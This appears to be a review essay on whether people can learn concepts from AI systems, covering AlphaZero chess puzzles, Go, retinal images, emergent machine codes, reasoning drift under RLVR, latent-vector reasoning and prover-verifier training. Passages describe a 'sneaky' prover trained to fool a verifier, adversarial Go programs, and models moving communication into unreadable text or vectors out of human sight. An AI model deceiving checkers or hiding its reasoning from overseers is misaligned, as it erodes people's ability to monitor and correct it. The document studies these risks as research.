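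They tested this on Qwen3.6-27B with reckless advice about extreme sports. After training with the usual method, 32% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when a user typed the English instruction, compared with 0.1% after training with the new word. For sports and finance, none of 21 typed prompts made the advice much more dangerous than the original model's. Training with the new word failed for sycophancy and harassment. In two other models, an automated search with access to the weights found prompts that brought back some of the reckless advice.

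A trained word can therefore have effects that its nearest English label does not. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) adds a quarantine token to training documents and bans the ordinary word "quarantine" from the text to keep the two separate.

Africa and Holmes also trained the model to write its new word, for instance to name the behaviour in a sample answer. In earlier versions, the model could only read the word. When Park and colleagues asked Mistral about "~kidmode", it sometimes made up words such as "poornessily", possibly as failed attempts at a word it had never learned to write. A model that can apply its new word to new examples could help to teach the word to a person.

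### Whether people can learn them

None of these studies tested whether a person could learn a new word. Programs or other models scored the answers, so the results show that the words are useful for controlling a model. A person can use such a word without understanding it, as when someone types "lack" to get a shorter recipe but doesn't know why it works. Most of the words also stood for things people already understand, such as brevity or flattery.

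A person would have to learn a new word for a machine concept differently from how a model does. The model receives a trained vector, while the person sees only an arbitrary spelling, such as "zib". The grandmasters who learned concepts from AlphaZero studied chess positions, not new words.

Gemma's word for "good" would make a suitable test of whether people can learn such words. Hewitt and colleagues read answers that Gemma had scored and noticed that it tends to give lower scores to answers that dispute a question's premise, even when the premise is false. People could study answers written with and without the new word, then predict Gemma's scores for new answers. Someone who had learned the word would expect a low score for a correct answer that begins "This premise is incorrect", while someone relying on the ordinary meaning of "good" would probably expect a high one.

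## Teaching machine concepts to human experts

If someone could predict a model's scores, that would show they had learned its concept, but not that the concept was useful. Board games can test both, because a player who has learned a useful concept should find better moves. The best-known possible example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, in March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's, at a stage when professionals usually preferred the third and fourth lines. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and AlphaGo won the game.

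According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play this move. But a rare move isn't necessarily evidence of a new concept, since it could also come from more calculation or, as Schut and colleagues add, from new ways of using familiar knowledge. To show that a program has a teachable concept, researchers need to find several positions that call for the same idea and show that people who study some of them can then solve others.

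### Comparing better and worse lines of play

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach human experts concepts from AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of their 2025 paper. AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Any concept that explained the difference was probably one AlphaZero had learned late in training.

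For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from its search, and ignored pairs that it rated about equally. They assumed that the preferred line contained more of some concept, and looked for a vector *v* that gave it the higher score at every step:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

while v · (better activation) ≥ v · (worse activation) at every step

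Minimising the sum favours vectors with few non-zero entries. A vector of zeros would meet the condition as written, so the invented example below requires the better line to score at least 1 higher.

| Step | Better line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 0) |

Both (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 1) score the better line exactly 1 higher at each step. Ignoring signs, the entries of the first add up to 1 and those of the second to 2, so the method chooses the first. In AlphaZero, the vectors had up to 16,384 entries. The researchers added worse lines that branched off at later moves, so fewer vectors fitted by accident. When a plan worked by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

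The researchers tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In one late layer, the conditions held in new positions 99% of the time for concepts describing which pieces were on the board, 92% for a set of strategic themes and 76% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish. Adding a theme's vector to AlphaZero's activations improved its answers to puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the program uses what the vector represents.

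### Two filters

Most of the vectors found without labels were of little use because they represented familiar ideas or applied to a single position. The researchers therefore filtered them, first by testing whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's first choice in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest.

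Students learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After fifty rounds of training, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. But training on the concept's examples also improved their play in random positions more than training on random positions did. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the examples being more instructive in general, rather than from the concept they shared.

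The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the first *k* directions in each set:

novelty = (squared error with directions from human games) − (squared error with directions from AlphaZero's games)

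A concept passed only if this was positive for every *k* they tried. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 in every 1,000 passed both.

The novelty score is weaker evidence than its name suggests, because it compares what happens in games, and grandmasters know many ideas that they seldom get to play. A concept could pass because AlphaZero reaches certain kinds of position more often than human players do, even if a grandmaster would recognise the idea immediately.

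### Four grandmasters

The more important test was therefore with four human players, whom the preprint thanks by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. Kramnik is a former world champion, Hou is a former women's world champion, and Gukesh won the world title in 2024, after the tests.

Each player worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random. They never told the players which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

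| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). (The preprint's percentages imply that the fourth player's final score was 7 out of 16.) Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

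The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make this gain very unlikely to be due to chance, but that figure seems too small. Scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, each by a whole number of puzzles, so the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is then less than three times its standard error, so it is still probably real but much less certain.

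The study also had no comparison group of players who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, though it did include such a comparison for the student networks. Seeing any of AlphaZero's solutions might have prompted the players to search for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. The final puzzles could also have been easier by chance, since each player had so few.

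The scoring could have hidden some learning too. In the final stage, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, which counted as a wrong answer.

### What the players learned

In one puzzle, the natural move puts White's bishop on the square e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn's advance.

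The grandmaster who studied this puzzle called AlphaZero's move "clever". In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to advance a pawn that shelters its own king, an idea the grandmaster described as "not natural". The grandmaster had solved none of the concept's first four puzzles but solved two of the four new ones.

The puzzles' common theme is hard to describe. The researchers mention placing one's pieces better, restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses, which would fit a great deal of good chess. They also compared the concept's vector with those of known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The player may have learned to use familiar ideas in positions where people usually wouldn't, rather than learning an entirely new idea. Either way, the examples taught something that neither the researchers nor the player could sum up in a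 phrase.

Another concept involved giving up material for space. A player found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed it in a later one, rejecting a pawn advance because Black could keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero's continuation showed that keeping the pawn would leave Black's rook badly placed. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may need more examples, so failing to learn it from four is no evidence that it can't be learned.

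Some differences between the players and AlphaZero may have nothing to do with concepts. People get tired and play against opponents who make mistakes, so they often simplify a winning position or choose a safe move over the best one. AlphaZero's training did not reward winning quickly or avoiding complications. A grandmaster who rejects its move may understand the idea but consider it impractical.

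### Go before and after AlphaGo

Results from four players can't show whether such learning lasts or spreads, but the records of professional Go cover many more people over a much longer time. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, all taken from the first 60 moves of each game. The researchers used the program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's best move.

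The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also departed from previously recorded sequences earlier in the game. The first new move in a game used to score 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. After superhuman programs appeared, first new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so new moves were on average only 0.09 points worse.

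There is good evidence that the players learned something they could apply in new positions, rather than just memorising the programs' moves. About 40% of all human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but quality also rose among the other 60%. It rose in moves 21 to 50 too, although 99% of games had left all previously recorded sequences by move 21, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's choice. We can't tell from this what the players learned, and it could be a few general preferences instead of a new concept.

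A natural experiment makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also describes research that dates the improvement to early 2017, when a free program became available, rather than to AlphaGo's victory the year before. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

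Over a longer period, the change looks smaller. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of opening moves changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, whereas players in the early 20th century had transformed the opening without computers. Beheim mainly counted the first two moves, while Shin and colleagues looked for the first departure at any point in a long sequence. Both findings could therefore be right if players kept their usual openings but changed the moves that followed.

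Beheim also notes that programs trained without human games arrived at openings much like those people already used. The overlap between Kim's two circles therefore seems large for Go, and Move 37 may have been less typical of what programs learn than its fame suggests.

People who learn from a machine may also fail to pass on what they gain. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, people solved a planning task in a chain, each learning from the one before. Adding an algorithm to the chain helped the people immediately after it, but the benefit soon disappeared further along. Professional Go players avoid this problem because they can keep consulting the program.

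Go players improved after studying the programs' moves and estimates of who was winning, and nobody had to read a network's activations. Schut and colleagues used activations to choose which positions to show grandmasters, but did not test whether the grandmasters learned more from those positions than from an equal number of AlphaZero's ordinary games.

### Telling sex from a photograph of the eye

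Doctors did not know that a photograph of the retina could reveal a person's sex until 2018, when Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported a neural network that could predict it. Given pairs of male and female eyes, the network ranked 97% of pairs correctly, where chance is 50%. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra et al., 2020) noted that the result had yet to be replicated.

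Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then trained a different network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. The network identified sex correctly in 86.5% of photographs from the same collection as its training data and 78.6% of photographs from elsewhere. They noted that clinicians were unaware of distinct differences between male and female retinas. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists can't tell them apart better than chance.

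People can measure some of the differences between men's and women's retinas. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a formula that predicts sex from colours, the paths of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Women's retinas had more green and blue and a more oval disc, for example. The formula scored 0.78 on young adults, compared with Poplin's 0.97 on the same scale. The studies used different groups of people, so we can't treat the gap as a measure of what only the network can detect.

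In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Parsa Delavari and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell sex from retinal photographs and went on to teach doctors to do the same. They studied images that highlighted the areas the network relied on and wrote down 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine held up in a second set of photographs, and five of those held up again in a third. In men's eyes, for example, the blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

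The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the doctors did no better than chance or than 31 people without medical expertise. After training, they improved significantly, with an effect size of 2.63. This measures the improvement relative to the variation in scores, so it indicates a large gain but not how many eyes the doctors classified correctly or how close they came to the network's performance.

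This is a clearer case of teaching than the chess study, because the doctors began at chance accuracy and the answers did not depend on the network's output. The network may still use something other than the five differences. Highlighted images gave the researchers ideas, but the later tests showed only that the differences exist in eyes, not whether the network relies on them.

### Findings from models of proteins and drugs

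Researchers have used similar methods to search biology models for scientific findings. In *InterPLM*, Elana Simon and James Zou (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that corresponded to known biological concepts, such as binding sites. One feature responded to a short pattern called a Nudix box, even in a protein whose entry in a major database lacked that label. Another database did list the pattern, which confirmed the finding but meant that biologists already had the information.

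Antibiotic discovery provides a stronger example. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Felix Wong and colleagues tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory, trained neural networks on the results, and used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds. For the promising ones, they searched for a small part of the molecule that was enough to produce a high score. Chemists could recognise this structure and look for it in other compounds.

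They then bought and tested 283 compounds. One of the resulting structural classes worked against drug-resistant bacteria, and a compound from it reduced infections in mice. The tests were independent of the networks' predictions, but the same team ran them, and success in mice doesn't show that a drug will work in people. The tests also confirmed that the compounds kill bacteria, but they are weaker evidence that the networks chose them for the right reason.

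### Contrasts, prior knowledge and a trusted answer

The chess and retinal studies both gave learners a contrast. The grandmasters could compare their own rejected move with AlphaZero's, and the doctors learned how male and female eyes differed. A contrast narrows what to look for, much as brief instructions about a shape helped novices to sex chicks. But none of these studies varied the teaching method, so we can't say how much the contrast contributed. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, which would let them create the contrasts they need.

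Learners' existing knowledge mattered more in chess than in the retinal study. A beginner who saw the bishop's detour would not understand why one pawn's advance made a queen sacrifice work. A grandmaster already knows thousands of such patterns as chunks and has to learn only how this one differs. In the retinal study, ophthalmologists initially did no better than people without medical training. Expertise may help less when the concept is a visible difference that experts have never had a reason to notice.

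All these tasks also had an answer that did not depend on how convincing the machine seemed. Medical records give a person's sex, and experiments show whether bacteria survive a drug. The chess study counted agreement with AlphaZero as success, which is reasonable because AlphaZero beats every human player. But a winning record can still mislead. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs that usually beat the Go program KataGo by exploiting its blind spots, even though amateurs could beat those programs.

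Language models often work on tasks with no such answer. Someone who learned Gemma's concept of a good answer, for instance, would also learn its tendency to mark down correct replies that dispute a false premise.

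## Text and codes that machines produce for themselves

The grandmasters and doctors learned from examples that researchers had chosen and arranged. Networks also produce messages for other networks and notes for their own later steps. If training rewards only the final result, nothing keeps these messages and notes readable to people.

### A game for two networks

The standard experiment on private codes goes back to a signalling game by the philosopher David Lewis, according to *ETHER* (2023). One network, the sender, sees an object and chooses symbols from a fixed set. A second network, the receiver, sees only the symbols and has to identify or describe the object. Both get a reward when the receiver is right. The symbols mean nothing at first and acquire meanings only as the two networks come to use them consistently.

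Satwik Kottur and colleagues (2017) turned this into a game of questions and answers. The answering network saw one of 64 objects, each with a colour, a shape and a style that could take four values apiece. The questioning network had to find out two of these three attributes by exchanging single symbols with it over two rounds. When each network had 64 symbols, the answering network could give every object its own symbol and ignore the questions. Such a code works for familiar objects, but its symbols are unrelated to one another, and the networks did badly on combinations of attributes they had not seen in training.

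When the researchers allowed the answering network only four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, the code became compositional, meaning that its parts had meanings that combined. The network could no longer name whole objects, so it used the same four symbols for colours when asked about colour and for shapes when asked about shape.

Later work found a weaker link between compositional codes and success. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), a sender described an object's attributes and a receiver rebuilt them. According to the summary in *Visual Referential Games Further the Emergence of Disentangled Representations* (2023), one kind of compositional code was sufficient but not necessary for networks to handle new combinations. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) describes research in which non-compositional codes sometimes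 did better. However, new learners picked up compositional codes more easily.

*Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021) changed the task so that senders had to describe a whole set of objects, such as everything red, instead of a single object. It also trained a model to combine the messages for two concepts into the message for both together. The better this model works, the more the code resembles a language with rules. A human reader needs such rules far more than the networks do, because the networks can learn every message separately.

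### When only the answer earns a reward

A language model has already been trained on English before this kind of training begins, so its text starts out readable but can drift away from ordinary English. Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) trained small language models to play such games with each other and found that the meanings of words shifted.

Developers train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the text that led to correct answers more likely. A correct answer gets the same reward whether or not a person can follow the working.

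Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measure how far a model's text has moved from human writing:

drift = average over prompts of Σ P ln(P ÷ π)

P is the probability that a person would write a particular piece of working and answer, and π is the model's probability of writing it. Suppose that at one point in the working, people write "so" 90% of the time and a symbol for "therefore" 10% of the time, while a model writes "so" only 1% of the time. The drift is 3.8. If the model writes "so" one time in a million, the drift is 12.1. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit under RLVR. Training on worked examples limits it, because the model must keep imitating a fixed body of text.

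Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the working, so the proof does not establish that readable reasoning always makes a model less accurate. A model could write ordinary English and still drift without limit by becoming ever more certain of the right answer, since people sometimes give a wrong one. They accept that the change can come entirely from the answers but still count it as drift. They argue that if a model wrote what people write when they fail at a problem and then answered correctly, its words could no longer have their usual meaning. They have not yet tested the theorem by experiment.

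Some practical evidence suggests that readability and performance can conflict. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and a penalty for mixing them made the text more readable but lowered performance.

Sullivan and Koller tested the effect of RLVR on readability. They trained each of three models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, twice on school maths problems: once with RLVR and once on worked examples. Other small models were then given part of the working, without the question, and predicted the answer it led to. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR text was harder to follow, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

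Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, so it mainly had to learn to stop after answering. The researchers infer that drift occurs when a model has to discover new ways of reasoning. This is plausible, but it rests on three small models and one set of problems. Copies of Llama that differed only in their random starting conditions had more trouble following one another's working after RLVR than after training on worked examples, and so did copies of Gemma. Each run therefore seems to have drifted in its own direction.

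### A card puzzle that turned into code

The clearest published example from a leading model is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model. Anthropic used other Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from training, and researchers read many of the summaries. In a few training environments with very long attempts, the model's reasoning filled up with invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis, but it usually became more normal shortly before the model used a tool or replied to a person.

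The most extreme case was a card puzzle, where most long attempts near the end of training began in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible. The published passage contains words joined by hyphens, rows of skull emojis marking many lines of play, German swear words and a long scream in capital letters.

Someone who knows solitaire can still decode parts of it. "K♣→t2" appears to mean moving the king of clubs to the second column. "{6♠ 9♥ 8♥}-FULL" appears to list three cards that fill all the spaces for setting cards aside, and the skulls seem to mark dead ends.

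Such passages were rare outside these environments, but Anthropic found the model's reasoning in general somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Some people who tried early versions also complained that its ordinary writing was hard to follow. Sullivan and Koller give a mild example of this style, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means "Only owners can merge."

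### Whether the unreadable parts do any work

Arun Jose (2025) found illegible passages in the reasoning of several leading models, and removing these passages made the models' answers considerably less accurate. This suggests that the passages were useful, although the cuts may also have confused the models by leaving gaps in the argument. When Jose had models answer the same question repeatedly, he found no correlation between how legible an attempt was and whether it succeeded.

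One way a passage could help a model is by compressing information. The card notation records which cards are where much more briefly than full sentences would. Sullivan and Koller also cite experiments in which Zhu and colleagues (2026) prompted language models to shorten text until people could not read it, with little loss to the models that read it afterwards.

A second possibility is that the passages add computation but no meaning. Each additional token gives a model another round of calculation before it answers. Jacob Pfau and colleagues (2024) found that even rows of dots can help a model solve problems whose parts it can work on in parallel.

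Other oddities may serve no purpose. RLVR rewards a successful attempt as a whole, so it can reinforce a scream or a German swear word that happened to appear in one. Finally, some passages may have a definite meaning that nobody can recover, perhaps because words changed meaning during training.

Compression and leftovers from training seem to account for much of the card puzzle. There is less evidence for meaning that people cannot recover, because a passage that baffles its first readers may still yield to someone who knows the task. An experiment could separate these explanations by replacing a strange passage with something else and letting the model continue:

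- If a plain English translation works as well, people can recover the meaning.
- If random symbols of the same length work as well, the passage contributed computing time or nothing.
- If neither works, the passage may hold information that the translation missed.

Researchers used paraphrases in a similar way to look for hidden codes in the explanations that natural language autoencoders write.

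### Text that suits machines but not people

Legibility also depends on the reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. They showed two weaker models increasingly long portions of each piece and recorded how often those models then solved the problem. The legibility score is the average success rate over all portions.

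Models that solved more problems tended to score slightly lower for legibility (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but came 11th for legibility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for legibility, and DeepSeek-R1 was close behind it on both. Both models wrote long, repetitive reasoning, which gave a weaker model more steps to follow.

Reasoning text that helps models learn can be hard for people to understand. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) trained models on several kinds of reasoning and asked people to rate each kind. Reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved the models most, but people found it the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding. They preferred short, correct steps generated by a program, which helped the models least. A weaker model is therefore not always a good substitute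 for a human reader, particularly when the text is long.

### Reasoning in vectors

Even the strangest reasoning text consists of tokens that a person can look at, but some researchers have removed the tokens. Normally a model picks a token and feeds that token's vector back in as the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that skips the choice of token and feeds the last activation straight back in.

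GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so choosing one conveys at most 15.6 bits. An activation of 768 numbers at 16 bits each holds 12,288 bits. Most of those bits probably don't matter, but an activation can represent several options at once, whereas choosing a token commits the model to one.

Training begins with ordinary written reasoning. At each later stage, one or two vectors replace another written step, until no written steps are left. Training scores the model only on the remaining text, so a vector has to help predict that text but doesn't have to carry the meaning of the step it replaced.

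The table compares Coconut with written reasoning, with immediate answers, and with a control in which a fixed "pause" token takes the place of each vector:

| Method | School maths | Logic puzzles with many false paths |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% (25 tokens) | 77.5% (49 tokens) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8 steps) | 97.0% (14 steps) |
| Pause tokens, same training stages | 24.1% | 96.6% |
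| No reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |

On the maths problems, Coconut used about a third as many steps as written reasoning but was less accurate. On the logic puzzles, it was far more accurate than written reasoning, but so was the version with pause tokens, which carry no information from one step to the next. The gain on the puzzles must therefore come mainly from the staged training. The maths results are better evidence that the vectors carry useful information.

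Hao and colleagues stopped the model partway and made it continue in words to see what the vectors held. In one puzzle built from invented words, after the first vector the model gave "lempus" the highest probability of the possible next steps, at 0.33. After the second vector, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different path. Someone who read only the most likely word after the first vector would have followed the wrong path.

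Later studies disagree about how much a reader loses. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that two such models could almost always solve logic problems without their vectors. Where the vectors were necessary, the researchers could decode the expected solution in up to 65–93% of the cases the model got right. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) claims that a simple linear map can accurately rebuild written steps from the vectors. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports that its own method did better than the alternatives but recovered every intermediate result in the right order for only about half of the questions.

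These models learned from written solutions, which makes their vectors easier to decode than those of a model that had found its own methods. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* describes a way to find a solution in the vectors without knowing it beforehand. Decoding worked worst on wrong answers, where people would need it most, and this method succeeded for only a minority of them.

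Decoders can also invent details. The decoder in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) sometimes wrote "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters". The paper calls such errors inconsequential because the arithmetic was still right, but a reader with only the decoded text could not tell which details were wrong.

### Passing vectors between models

Models that work together usually exchange text, which the sender has to write and the receiver has to read one piece at a time. They can exchange internal states instead. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes several kinds of message:

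| What the sender passes | Example |
|---|---|
| An average of token vectors, weighted by their probabilities | CIPHER |
| The activation at the last token | AC |
| A sequence of activations from the last layer | Interlat |
| The key-value cache | Cache-to-Cache, LatentMAS |

A weighted average of word vectors preserves the sender's uncertainty, whereas in text the sender would have to choose one word. If it assigns a probability of 70% to "mouse" and 30% to "rabbit", then with the invented network's vectors it passes on 0.7 × (1, −2, 3) + 0.3 × (2, −1, 1) = (1.3, −1.7, 2.4).

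A model's key-value cache stores the results of reading a text. For each token, every layer stores a key, which is used to calculate how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information passed to them. *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains how a receiving model can attach a sender's cache directly to its own and continue as if it had read the same text, provided both are copies of the same model. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains an adapter that translates the cache between different models.

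Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, built a much smaller adapter that passes on only what the receiver doesn't already have. In early experiments it was 8.5 times faster than text and produced 23% more answers that exactly matched the correct one. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also reports better accuracy and speed than text, without extra training. All these figures come from the methods' developers.

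When models exchange caches instead of text, people lose the transcript. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value for every token, each made up of 1,024 16-bit numbers. The cache for a 500-token message then holds 524 million bits. A person could read the message in about a minute and a half, but would need about 20 months to take in the cache at 10 bits a second. Much of the cache is surely redundant, but a reader would still need a decoder, which might invent details.

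### Rewarding text that a weaker reader can check

If private codes arise because nothing rewards readability, developers could add a reward for it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

Researchers first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Hired judges had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and they became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

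The researchers then trained two models against each other. A large model, the prover, writes solutions and receives one of two instructions. As a "helpful" prover it should write a correct solution that convinces a smaller model, the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover it should write a convincing solution that is wrong. Each round has two stages:

1. Train a fresh verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from provers in earlier rounds.
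2. Train the prover to do well in both roles against this verifier.

In the most successful version, the program subtracts the average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average gets a reward of −1. A solution above the average gets the difference as its reward if it suits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one), and minus the difference if it doesn't. For example, a wrong solution that scores 2.5 above the average gives the sneaky prover a reward of 2.5 and the helpful prover −2.5, so the helpful prover is penalized most for mistakes that look convincing.

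Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. The human judges, who took no part in the training, became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for right answers, and Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax.

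Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover was weak. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard for people to check, perhaps because the prover could more easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

This is the best evidence so far that pressure from another machine can make text easier for people to check. But it covers only short maths problems with known answers, and the ratings of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning suggest the benefit might not extend to every kind of text. The training also helps people spot errors without necessarily showing them how the model reached its answer, since a solution can be easy to check even if the model found the answer another way.

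Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the legibility tax by reasoning in whatever form works best and then writing a separate proof for people. This would suit a maths problem, where the proof is enough to check the answer. It would help much less with a question about the model's plans, because the evidence would remain in the private reasoning.
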